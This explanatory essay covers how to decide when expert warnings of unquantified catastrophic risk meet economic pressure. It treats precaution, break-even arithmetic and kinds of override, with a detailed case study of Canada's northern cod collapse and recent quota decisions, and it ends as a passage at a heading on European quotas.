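# When economic pressure meets expert warnings of catastrophic risk that nobody can quantify

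## Unquantified risk, precaution and what counts as an override

Governments and companies sometimes have to decide whether to continue a profitable activity after their own experts have warned that it could end in disaster. Fisheries ministers face this choice when scientists fear for a fish stock. Regulators of gas fields and nuclear plants, managers of space launches and, in recent years, developers of artificial intelligence face it too. Holding back brings immediate losses that anyone can count, such as jobs, revenue or ground to a competitor. The experts can describe the disaster but cannot say how likely it is. The engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, for instance, could give no figure for the chance that cold weather would cause a failure.

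A risk is unquantified when people can describe the possible harm but have no agreed method for assigning it a probability. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for a century about how to act on such risks.

### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know the odds, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not. An insurer faces risk because it knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand burn down each year. Someone in a situation without close precedent faces uncertainty because there is no group of similar cases to count.

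Knight allowed that even a one-off event can have a real probability if someone can calculate it, as with a single bet at known odds. He also conceded that, in a single case, whether the probability can be calculated may make no difference to how people behave. They form an opinion, express it as odds, and feel about those odds much as they would about any others. So when an official presses an expert for a number, the expert can nearly always give a probability, but it may be based on nothing except opinion.

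Decision theorists now usually distinguish between risk, uncertainty and ignorance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, they don't know all the possible outcomes. An expert warning about an unquantified risk normally falls under uncertainty, often a milder form in which the expert has a vague sense of how likely the harm is but can't make it precise.

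### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", is the best-known proposal for acting under such conditions. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) traced a precursor to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and reported variations on the idea in at least fourteen international documents. These variations differ a good deal in strength.

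Governments adopted the standard weak version of the precautionary principle in 1992, at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, a state may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment where serious or irreversible damage threatens. A government may still do nothing because the measure costs too much or because the damage would be slight.

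The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from 1998, when about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met in Wisconsin and drew up the *Wingspread Statement*. The statement calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

A burden of proof is the rule, stated or not, about what someone must show before a decision goes one way. The more familiar rule requires critics to show that an activity is dangerous before a regulator stops it. Reversing the burden requires the promoter to show that the activity is safe before the regulator allows it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the promoter then has to reach some threshold of evidence, just as the critic did before, and the real dispute is about how high that threshold should be. Opponents of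 the strong version have objected that it would stop all progress because nobody can prove safety with certainty, which the encyclopedia treats as a misconception. Arcuri (2007), as summarised by the encyclopedia, points out that companies have a reason to investigate if they must demonstrate safety, but a reason not to look if they may operate until somebody proves harm.

Researchers usually start by assuming that an activity and a harm are unconnected, and they design their tests to avoid reporting a connection that does not exist. Avoiding these false positives leads to more false negatives, which are real connections that the tests miss. In ordinary research a false negative delays knowledge, but a regulator who applies the same standard may go on licensing something dangerous for as long as the evidence falls a little short.

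### The break-even probability

Some arithmetic makes plain how much can depend on the burden of proof. Suppose that going ahead with a project brings a gain B whatever happens afterwards, that a disaster would cost L, and that the probability of disaster is p. The expected value of going ahead is then B − pL, which is above zero only when

p < B / L.

The break-even probability is B/L, where B is the gain from acting and L is the loss if disaster follows. At that probability, the expected loss from acting equals the gain. If the gain is $100 million and the disaster would cost $50 billion, the break-even probability is 0.2%, or one in 500.

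Now suppose an expert can honestly say only that the probability is between 0.01% and 5%. At 0.01%, the expected loss is $5 million and the project comes out $95 million ahead. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 billion and the project comes out $2.4 billion behind. The break-even point lies inside the range, so the expert's estimate doesn't settle whether the project is worth the risk.

Asking for a single best guess does not make the calculation reliable. The midpoint of the range is about 2.5%, far above break-even. But the top of the range is 500 times the bottom, and many analysts would average such a wide range on a logarithmic scale, which gives 0.22%, only just above break-even. If the expert had put the bottom at 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the same method would have given 0.16%, which is below break-even and supports going ahead. It is hard to believe that anyone knows the project well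 enough to tell 0.01% from 0.005%.

So the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Two regulators can read the same report and do the same calculation, yet one will let the project go ahead because nobody has proved that the danger exceeds 0.2%, while the other will stop it because nobody has proved that the danger is below 0.2%.

The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. If the law caps the company's liability at $2 billion, others bear the remaining $48 billion. The company's own break-even probability is then 5%, so it can expect to profit from going ahead across almost all of the expert's range. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, one of the critics discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to cost-benefit analysis because it adds up gains and losses without regard to who has them.

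Some theorists would leave probabilities out altogether. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means holding back, since forgoing $100 million is better than a net loss of $49.9 billion. But maximin would give the same answer if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion. Gardiner (2006), one of the rule's defenders in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore limits it with conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. The probabilities must be unknown or very uncertain, the threatened outcomes must be both realistic and unacceptable, and the decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that caution guarantees. Economic pressure makes the condition about gains hard to meet, because people whose jobs depend on a fishery care a great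 deal about what they would give up by closing it.

### The value of waiting

The break-even calculation treats the decision as now or never. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by the economist Claude Henry examined what changes when a decision-maker can wait and learn before doing something irreversible. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains their idea with the example of a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farmland, but cannot bring back once it is cleared.

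Take two periods and some invented figures. Farmland yields 60 in each period. The standing forest yields 30 in the first period. Its value in the second is unknown at the start: there is a 40% chance that it will be 150, perhaps because the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic material, and a 60% chance that it will be only 10. The owner finds out which at the start of the second period. The expected values are:

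- clear now: 60 + 60 = 120
- commit now to keeping the forest for good: 30 + (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10) = 96
- wait, then choose: 30 + (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60) = 126

A conventional cost-benefit study compares only clearing the forest now with preserving it permanently, and on these figures it favours clearing. Waiting is better than both, because an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it does not. Economists call the advantage of waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, here 6, the quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the value of keeping the choice open is never negative and does not depend on the owner being risk-averse.

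The case for keeping the forest depends on learning. If the owner would know no more in the second period than in the first, keeping the forest for now is worth 30 plus the larger of 66 (the forest's expected value) and 60 (the farmland's). That comes to 96, so clearing is again the better choice.

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports waiting for better information only if the trees stay standing in the meantime, as they do when the owner in the example postpones the clearing. An official who commissions a study while the clearing goes on can also claim to be waiting for better information, but is postponing restraint while the forest shrinks.

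In real decisions, holding back can also do permanent damage. In the OECD handbook's example of climate policy, a country can't recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if warming proves mild, but warming that builds up during a delay may be irreversible. A fishing port can likewise lose its boats and crews during a closure, while an overfished stock can take decades to recover, as Canada's northern cod has. Both sides can therefore cite the value of waiting, and the decision depends on which loss is larger and harder to undo. The value of waiting is also not always large. A study of Costa Rican forests described in the handbook found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

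### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein rejects the strong principle because he thinks it gives no guidance. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a ban on creating risks forbids them all. A country that closes its nuclear reactors for safety may burn more coal, which also kills people. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some aspects of a risk and ignore others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they think of nature as benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how improbable some of these are. They also overlook the side effects of regulation.

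This complaint is fair against anyone who counts the dangers on only one side of a decision, but it is weaker as a refutation of precaution in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall (2011) replied that it rests on two hidden assumptions, that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most official versions apply only to serious or irreversible damage, and in many historical cases, including asbestos, letting an activity continue did far more harm than restricting it would have.

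Sunstein went on to defend a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, and that politicians may delay without justification when precautions cost money now and the benefits lie far in the future. He also relied on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The point about politicians matters most for decisions under economic pressure, since it justifies a rule partly by the failings of the people who will apply it.

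In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel holds that the principle has many versions, each with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. In his view, these parts must be proportional to one another, which requires consistency and efficiency. A version is consistent if it never recommends against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

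Fishing shows how the consistency test works. A rule to restrict anything that might seriously harm a coastal community fails the test. It would require a minister to cut the catch, because a collapse of the stock would ruin the ports, but it would also forbid the cut, because the cut itself would hurt the ports. A rule to restrict fishing wherever credible evidence points to a collapse of the stock passes, because cutting the catch does not make a stock collapse. This second rule avoids the paralysis that worried Sunstein, but partly by leaving the ports out of the definition of harm. Somebody still has to decide how much their livelihoods should count, and the consistency test alone cannot settle that.

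Sunstein has also called the weak principle trivial, since everybody agrees that regulators need not wait for absolute proof. Steel disagrees. Standard cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a government that takes the weak principle seriously has to find another way to decide when nobody has them. Officials have also often used a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

### What counts as an override

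A precautionary finding is a conclusion by the people responsible for assessing a risk that restraint is needed even though nobody has proved the harm. An override is a decision to go against that finding for reasons such as jobs, revenue, a schedule or a rival's progress, rather than because of new evidence about the risk.

Weighing costs does not in itself override expert warnings. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a matter of degree, with trade-offs between risks. Conventional risk management also leaves room for costs. Scientists first estimate the danger, and officials then weigh costs alongside the values and interests of the people affected when they choose a response.

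Scientists might advise a government to keep the year's catch of a fish species below 100,000 tonnes. Ministers can weigh costs without overriding that advice, for example by choosing the cheapest way to stay under the limit or by distributing the cuts to spare the poorest ports. If they raise the limit to 110,000 tonnes because a new survey found more fish, they are responding to evidence. They override the advice if they set the limit at 130,000 tonnes to save jobs, with no new survey.

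The ministers may still have been right, because assessors can be too cautious and restraint can be ruinous. Calling their decision an override means that they set a finding aside, whether or not the decision was sound. Its soundness depends on whether they believed the danger was as great as the scientists said, and on whether the benefits were worth it even so.

Overrides take at least five forms. The clearest is open rejection, in which the ministers accept that the advice is sound but allow 130,000 tonnes anyway and give their reasons. Voters, courts and other scientists can then dispute those reasons.

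Ministers or their officials reinterpret the evidence when they read the same survey more hopefully, perhaps by taking the top of the scientists' range for the size of the stock as the best estimate. A wide range usually contains some figure that permits the decision people already prefer. A good test of their reading is whether they would have accepted equally thin evidence for a cut.

Deferral for study lets the boats go on catching 130,000 tonnes while scientists research whether this is dangerous. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is directed against this practice, and Steel likewise requires that uncertainty never lead to continual delay. Some studies are still worth having. A serious one comes with a deadline, a lower catch limit in the meantime, and a statement of which results would lead to a cut.

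Rule revision means changing a safety threshold or commitment when it would require restraint, or shortly before. For example, the law may close a fishery once the stock falls below 200,000 tonnes, and ministers may lower that threshold to 150,000 when the stock is at 210,000 and shrinking. Rules do need revision as knowledge improves, so most of the evidence that a revision is an override comes from its timing and the stated reason. A change made a month before the closure is more suspect than one that biologists proposed years earlier.

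Softening advice before it is delivered leaves the least trace. Scientists who expect a refusal might recommend 120,000 tonnes instead of 100,000, or a manager might cut the worst scenario from the report before ministers see it. The record then shows no decision against a finding, because decision-makers never received the original finding. Outsiders learn of this, if at all, from drafts, emails and later testimony. Softened advice and hopeful reinterpretation both let the cost of restraint influence the estimate of the danger, so decision-makers may accept a trade-off without knowing it.

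### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome instead of by the information the decision-makers had. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Christian Munthe argues in his ethics of risk that a responsible decision is one that people can defend given what they knew at the time, even if it ends badly.

At the stakes in the earlier example, a project with a 5% chance of disaster is a terrible bet, because that is 25 times the break-even probability. Yet 19 out of 20 such projects end well, and their backers look vindicated. Conversely, a project with a 0.01% chance of disaster was a good bet even if it turns out to be the one in ten thousand that fails. Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is either 0.01% or 5%, and both are equally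 plausible at first. After ten years without a disaster, there is still a 37% chance that the higher figure is correct.

Warnings that people heed have the opposite problem. If the ministers cut the catch and the stock survives, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have collapsed, and the ports have lost income over a danger that never appeared. The famous cases are also a skewed sample. One much-cited collection, which Sunstein calls valuable, covers hazards such as asbestos that governments were too slow to address. Warnings that came to nothing seldom lead to an official inquiry, which leaves far less on record about how often expert warnings turn out to be wrong.

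## Canada's northern cod, from the first warnings to the reopened fishery

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where most of the coastal towns grew up around fishing for them. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, reports that the stock yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950 with no obvious sign of decline. European trawlers then began fishing the outer banks where the cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked in 1968 at 810,000 tonnes, of which foreign fleets took nearly 690,000, and by 1978 it had fallen to about 139,000.

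In 1973, international managers introduced a total allowable catch (TAC), a legal limit on each year's catch. They set it too high to restrain the fleets, which caught about 372,000 tonnes in 1974 under a limit of 657,000. In 1977 Canada claimed a 200-nautical-mile fishing zone, took charge of the stock and cut the foreign share. From 1984 Canadian managers aimed to take roughly a sixth of the catchable northern cod each year. This target was based on a standard fishing rate called F0.1, at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the catch as it would in an unfished stock.

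In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby projected that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies had already borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. The catch limit rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, but it never went higher.

### How the estimate stayed too high

Small inshore boats using traps, gillnets and lines caught 113,000 tonnes in 1982 but only 72,000 in 1986. Over the same years, the offshore catch, mostly by trawlers, rose from 117,000 tonnes to 179,000. Jake Rice, who joined the federal fisheries department in 1982 and later became its chief scientist, told the University of Washington website Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the stock assessments of 1985 and 1986, when trends were moving in an unexpected direction and the scientists could not explain why.

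Scientists calculated the size of the stock mainly from past catches. Once boats had fished out a generation of cod, they could add up the landings, allow for natural deaths and work out how many fish there must have been. They couldn't do this for fish still in the sea, so for recent years they judged abundance by how much offshore trawlers caught per hour and how much a research vessel caught on its autumn survey.

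Trawlers' catch rates can stay high while a stock shrinks. Suppose ten fishing grounds each hold 10,000 tonnes of cod, and a trawler catches two tonnes an hour on any of them. The stock then falls by half, and the survivors crowd onto five grounds. Each of those still holds 10,000 tonnes, so skippers who know where the fish are still catch two tonnes an hour. A research vessel that tows its net across all ten grounds would find its average catch halved. The Canadian trawlers worked in winter on cod that had gathered to spawn, so their catch rates were a poor guide to the number of fish elsewhere.

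Better boats and equipment have the same effect. If a fleet becomes twice as good at finding fish while the stock grows by half, catch rates triple. Canadian trawlers' catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy, three of the department's own scientists, attribute part of that rise to a more efficient fleet.

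The research survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rates did, and the scientists usually settled on a figure midway between the two. Baird and colleagues write that nothing justified giving either set of data more weight. When survey catches were low in 1984 and 1985, the scientists suspected that unusually cold water had kept cod away from the net, partly because some lightly fished flatfish had also declined. The 1986 survey figure was very high, and the sudden jump was easier for them to accept because they already doubted the two low years. In 1987 they estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes, enough to support a catch of about 290,000 tonnes the next year.

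Later analysis confirmed that the 1984 and 1985 surveys had been too low. But the 1986 survey was far too high, and the stock that year was only about 60% of the estimate. Like the department, an outside review of the inshore fishery in 1987 overestimated the stock.

### 125,000 tonnes or 235,000

The scientists began to correct the mistake in autumn 1988. By January 1989 they had the full year's data and a less subjective calibration method. They advised that the F0.1 standard now allowed a catch of only 125,000 tonnes, less than half the existing limit. On 8 February the fisheries minister set a provisional limit of 235,000 tonnes, which would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Four days later the government appointed a panel under Leslie Harris to review the science.

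The minister had cut the limit by 31,000 tonnes, 22% of the 141,000-tonne cut that scientists had advised. His claim about the stock had some scientific support, since the scientists projected that a catch of 235,000 tonnes would leave about as many tonnes of cod in the sea at the start of 1990 as a year earlier. So he had rejected their standard for rebuilding the stock, not a forecast that it would collapse.

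*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), the panel's February 1990 report, found that boats had been fishing at least twice as hard since 1977 as managers intended. It put fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, at 0.45 or higher, and called for cutting it to 0.30 or less immediately and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. If natural mortality is 0.2, a common assumption for cod, these three rates mean catching about 33%, 24% and 16% of the fish each year. On an unchanged stock, the first cut would have reduced the 1989 catch of 253,000 tonnes to about 180,000, and the second to about 126,000, almost exactly what the scientists had advised.

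The panel also showed how much the estimate of fishing mortality depended on which years of trawler catch rates were included. Using all catch rates since 1978 gave an estimate of 0.34 for 1988. Leaving out the years before 1982, when the fleet was still improving quickly, raised the estimate to 0.48.

The minister released the report on 30 March and accepted its "basic principles", but refused a further cut that year because of the hardship it would cause. The decisions of these years compare with the advice as follows.

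| Year | Scientific advice | Limit (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | Government's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 125,000 tonnes | 235,000 | 253,000 | Fewer job losses, stock kept near its present size |
| 1990 | Harris panel: fishing mortality down to 0.30 at once | 199,262 | 219,000 | A further cut would cause additional hardship |
| 1991 | Harris panel: down to 0.20 as soon as feasible | 190,000 | 150,000 | Limits to reflect science, industry's views and social and economic effects |
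| 1992 | 50,000 tonnes (June) | 185,000, then 120,000 in February | Fishing closed in July | Conservation |

The Harris panel saw why cuts were so hard to make. Ottawa managed the fish, but the province licensed the processing plants and helped fishermen buy boats. Every new licence or loan meant another person who expected enough fish to make a living and pressed for a higher catch limit. The panel also thought that excess boats and gear could hide how heavily people were fishing, because scientists would underestimate the effort behind each tonne landed.

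Yet even this panel did not foresee what followed. It saw no "immediate threat to the survival" of the stock and thought that nothing drastic had happened. But its members worried that few young fish were entering the stock, so that recent catches would lead to a serious decline.

In February 1992 the minister cut that year's limit by 35%, which closed the offshore fishery and affected as many as 8,000 jobs. Canada then asked the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing beyond the Canadian zone, to check its figures. NAFO scientists met in June and found the stock at or near its lowest recorded level. Estimates of the spawning stock ranged from 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. The scientists considered 50,000 tonnes a wise catch for the year under the F0.1 standard. They could not say what had caused the decline and would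 not make projections beyond 1992.

On 2 July the government announced a two-year moratorium, which lasted 32 years. The government offered emergency payments, later set at between $225 and $406 a week, to about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers. Sustainable Fisheries UW puts the total put out of work at about 30,000, in the largest industrial closure in Canadian history.

### Error, override or cold water

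Until 1988 ministers mostly followed their scientists' advice, which was wrong. Heavy fishing in those years resulted from a scientific failure, though an understandable one given how few years of data the department had. The Harris panel thought scientists had become too committed to the belief that their strategy was working. Inshore fishermen had been openly sceptical, and the panel thought their doubts might have served as a warning.

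In both 1989 and 1990, the minister overrode findings that called for much less fishing, citing jobs or hardship. The 1989 decision was also a deferral for study, since the higher limit applied while the panel did its work. The panel then supported a deep cut, which the minister declined to make. He had some reason to hesitate in early 1989, because his scientists had just halved their advice within two years and might have changed it again. That excuse was much weaker by March 1990, after the independent panel had endorsed their method.

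If everyone had kept to 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, the catch would have been about 247,000 tonnes smaller in total. That is a lot compared with a spawning stock of perhaps 400,000 tonnes, although the catch also included younger cod. Avoiding the overrides would actually have saved less, because European fleets were fishing just outside the Canadian zone and ignoring a NAFO ban.

Cold water is the strongest rival explanation. Temperatures off Newfoundland had been falling since the mid-1980s, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At 2.5, more than nine in ten adult cod die of natural causes in a year. The spawning stock kept falling until 1995,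 three years into the moratorium, which fishing alone can hardly explain.

Some of those deaths may have been unrecorded catches. The Harris panel thought boats might be discarding more than 30,000 tonnes of cod a year, and the scientists' model treats any unrecorded catch as natural deaths. Cold water also does not excuse the high catch limits, because a stock twice as large would have left twice as many survivors to breed, even if nine in ten fish were going to die whatever ministers did.

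Foreign overfishing and seals explain less of the decline. On average, only 3 to 5% of the stock was outside the Canadian zone, and Rice recalls that patrols ruled out foreign boats as the main cause. The NAFO scientists thought the growing number of seals had probably contributed to the decline but could not account for it.

The fisheries biologist Jeffrey Hutchings and colleagues made a more serious accusation in a 1997 article, *Is Scientific Inquiry Incompatible with Government Information Control?* They argued that the department had interfered with its scientists' conclusions and misrepresented the science to the public. If they were right, the science was partly overridden before any advice reached a minister. The account by Baird and colleagues shows how easily that could happen even without orders, since scientists with no fixed rule for choosing between conflicting figures can drift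 towards the welcome one. But suppression can't explain the largest gap between advice and policy, because the minister received the figure of 125,000 tonnes and still set the quota at 235,000.

The cut of February 1992, to nearly the level that scientists had advised for 1989, suggests roughly how many jobs would have been lost by following their advice, up to 8,000. The closure eliminated more than twice as many, and for much longer. In 1989 nobody had those figures or had estimated the probability of a collapse. Cold water might have forced a closure even after a deep cut, in which case the region would have lost the 8,000 jobs early and the rest later. The advice was still sound, because it was based on a weak generation of young fish that scientists could already see.

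### A lower threshold and a reopened fishery

The stock stayed very low through the 1990s and began to recover substantially around 2010. Small inshore fisheries continued for most of the moratorium. In 2010 the department set a limit reference point, the level below which it considers a stock seriously harmed and in the "critical zone". It chose 851,000 tonnes of spawning fish, the average for the 1980s, according to *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*, a chronology by Memorial University Libraries. In 2018 the stock was at 37% of that level.

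In October 2023 the department adopted a new model and a far lower threshold, set at 40% of the spawning stock that would in theory support the largest sustainable catch. The change immediately moved northern cod from the critical zone into the "cautious zone" above it. Paul Regular, who leads the assessment, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the amount of cod in the water had not changed, only scientists' interpretation of it.

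The scientific reasons for revising the rule predate the decision, though the fishery's reopening eight months later invites suspicion that the department wanted to permit more fishing. Rice says scientists had realised by the 2010s that colder, fresher water had made the stock less productive, and that managers agreed the old target was out of reach. In his account, the department had been slow to change it. This kind of revision is still a problem, because a threshold that falls whenever a stock becomes less productive gives the least protection to stocks that have already suffered the most damage.

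The reopening itself is easier to judge. In a memo of 6 May 2024, officials gave the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, three options:

- keep the small inshore fishery, at 13,000 tonnes
- reopen a commercial fishery at 15,000 tonnes, for inshore boats and Indigenous groups
- reopen at 18,000 tonnes and readmit the offshore fleet

Officials advised against reopening the commercial fishery and cautioned that a catch of 18,000 tonnes might increase the risk of the stock falling back into the critical zone, according to FFAW-Unifor's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery Against Recommendation* (2024). FFAW-Unifor, the fish harvesters' union, was suing the minister at the time, largely because it wanted the offshore boats kept out. The trade magazine National Fisherman also reported this advice, and said that political advisers in the minister's office thought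 reopening would be "politically a victory".

On 26 June Lebouthillier chose 18,000 tonnes. All six members of parliament from her party in the province had urged her to reopen the fishery, according to a CBC extract in Saving Seafood (2024). She had also been assured in the same memo that reopening would comply with the Fisheries Act. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) defended the decision by citing benefits for coastal communities, with over 90% of the catch going to inshore boats and Indigenous groups. In October a federal court refused the union's request to suspend the decision.

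This was also an override, because officials had already taken the latest science into account and the case for going further was political. The minister exceeded the recommendation by 5,000 tonnes, about 1.5% of that year's spawning stock as scientists now estimate it. Much less was at stake than in 1989, when the limit exceeded the advice by 110,000 tonnes.

### From 18,000 tonnes to 59,000

In 2025 a new minister, Joanne Thompson, more than doubled the catch limit to 38,000 tonnes. That spring's assessment had estimated the spawning stock at about 524,000 tonnes, twice the new threshold, with a more than 99% chance that it was out of the critical zone. Rebecca Schijns, a fisheries scientist at the conservation charity Oceana Canada, called the decision "a political choice made under pressure". Rice disagreed because he did not think any fishing policy could make the stock much larger under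 present ocean conditions.

In March 2026 scientists estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes and found a 70% chance that it was in the "healthy zone", which begins at twice the threshold. Thompson raised the catch limit to 59,000 tonnes in June. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) described this as a harvest of 12%, based on science and balanced against economic opportunity.

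The improvement from one year to the next is partly due to changes in measurement. The 2026 assessment lowered the estimate for January 2025 from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000. Judging by the ratios in the two assessments, it also lowered the threshold from about 262,000 tonnes to about 238,000. With the earlier threshold, the healthy zone would have begun at about 524,000 tonnes, and the stock would barely have reached it. The scientists acknowledge that the stock's status has tended to improve by more than the change in its size would justify. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* also attributes the "healthy" label largely to the changed thresholds.

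Ministers now get a set of probabilities, which they lacked in 1989. The 2026 assessment projected the stock to the start of 2029 for several levels of yearly removals by all fishing combined.

| Yearly removals (tonnes) | Chance that the stock shrinks | Chance of critical zone | Chance of healthy zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% | 79% |
| 42,867 (as in 2025) | 36% | 3% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% | 60% |
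| 85,734 | 53% | 8% | 53% |

The new limit brings total removals to more than 65,000 tonnes once foreign and recreational catches are included, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). That total is close to the one in the third row of the table. Compared with keeping removals at the 2025 level, the catch is about 21,400 tonnes a year higher, or 64,000 over three years, and the chance that the stock enters the critical zone by 2029 is about two percentage points higher.

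Under the break-even rule, an added risk of 2% makes the extra fishing worthwhile unless a return to the critical zone would reduce future catch by more than 3.2 million tonnes (64,000 ÷ 0.02). That is about 50 years of fishing at the new level, longer than the moratorium lasted. If the added risk were 10%, the figure would fall to 640,000 tonnes, or about ten years. This calculation leaves out losses from the stock shrinking but staying above the threshold, but it shows why people can defend the increase if they trust the model and object if they don't.

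There are good reasons to be cautious about the projections. Natural mortality has varied between 0.22 and 0.88 since 1995, depending largely on capelin, and the projections do not directly account for the difficulty of predicting capelin. The scientists also left out all tagging data since 2020 because fishermen had returned fewer tags than expected, which made fishing look lighter than the catches and surveys implied. Nobody yet knows why so few tags were returned. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) had recommended keeping total removals at 42,867 tonnes, citing uncertainty in the model and the need to see sustained growth first.

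The case for fishing has also improved. Capelin are near their highest level since the collapse, the cod are in better condition, and fishing mortality in 2025 was 0.04, less than a tenth of the rate the Harris panel found. The harvesters' union, which had gone to court over the reopening in 2024, welcomed the 2026 assessment. Sustainable Fisheries UW argued in 2025 that the spawning stock was comparable in size to those of Iceland and the Barents Sea, north of Norway, but that Canadian boats fished it at a tiny fraction of the rate. That comparison supports higher catches only if northern cod can replace their losses as quickly as those stocks do. From 2017 to 2024 the stock produced almost nothing beyond what it needed to stay the same size, and 2025 was the first clearly better year.

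On this evidence, the 2026 limit does not fit the definition of an override. Scientists gave the minister the risks for a range of catches. In 1989 the department had an agreed maximum rate of fishing for this stock, known as F0.1, but it has none now, so a minister can choose a riskier catch without contradicting any stated finding.

Supporters of the increase also rely on yearly reviews. Carey Bonnell, an executive at the fishing company Ocean Choice International, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that managers could change course after any bad survey, but they can do this only if there is a survey. The department carried out no full assessment in 2022, when its research ships had mechanical trouble and the weather was bad. After retiring one of the ships, it announced that there would be no full assessment in 2023 either. Its 2025 survey was incomplete, and the projections behind the new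 limit do not account for the gaps.

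## Fishing limits above scientific advice in Europe, and the US law against them

In 1989 Canada's fisheries minister could allow nearly twice the catch his scientists had advised, because no law stopped him. European ministers can still exceed scientific advice for many stocks. The US Congress barred fisheries managers from doing so in 2006.

### From advice to quota

Most advice on European fish stocks comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. Where the data are good enough, ICES bases its advice on the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch a stock can support indefinitely. If the spawning stock falls below a trigger level, ICES lowers the recommended fishing rate in proportion. If it falls below a lower level, the limit biomass, the fish may no longer reproduce properly, and ICES often advises catching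 nothing. For stocks with too little data to estimate MSY, ICES uses simpler rules and gives what it calls precautionary advice.

The European Commission proposes limits based on the advice, and ministers from the member states decide on the proposals, in December for most Atlantic stocks. Because many of the fish cross borders, the EU also has to negotiate with Britain, Norway and other coastal states. Britain and the EU are supposed to agree by 10 December. If they have no deal by 20 December, they must set provisional limits at the level ICES advised, according to the General Court of the European Union's *ClientEarth AISBL v Council of the European Union* (2025).

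In principle, that default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to catch more, but it has not lasted long. The two sides agreed their limits for 2022 on 21 December 2021, a day late, and in March the EU replaced its provisional limits with the negotiated ones, backdated to January.

Britain's quotas from the 2026 talks were worth about £964 million, £136 million less than the year before, according to the UK Government's *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026*. Ministers were therefore already making large cuts when they decided against going further.

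### How often limits exceed the advice

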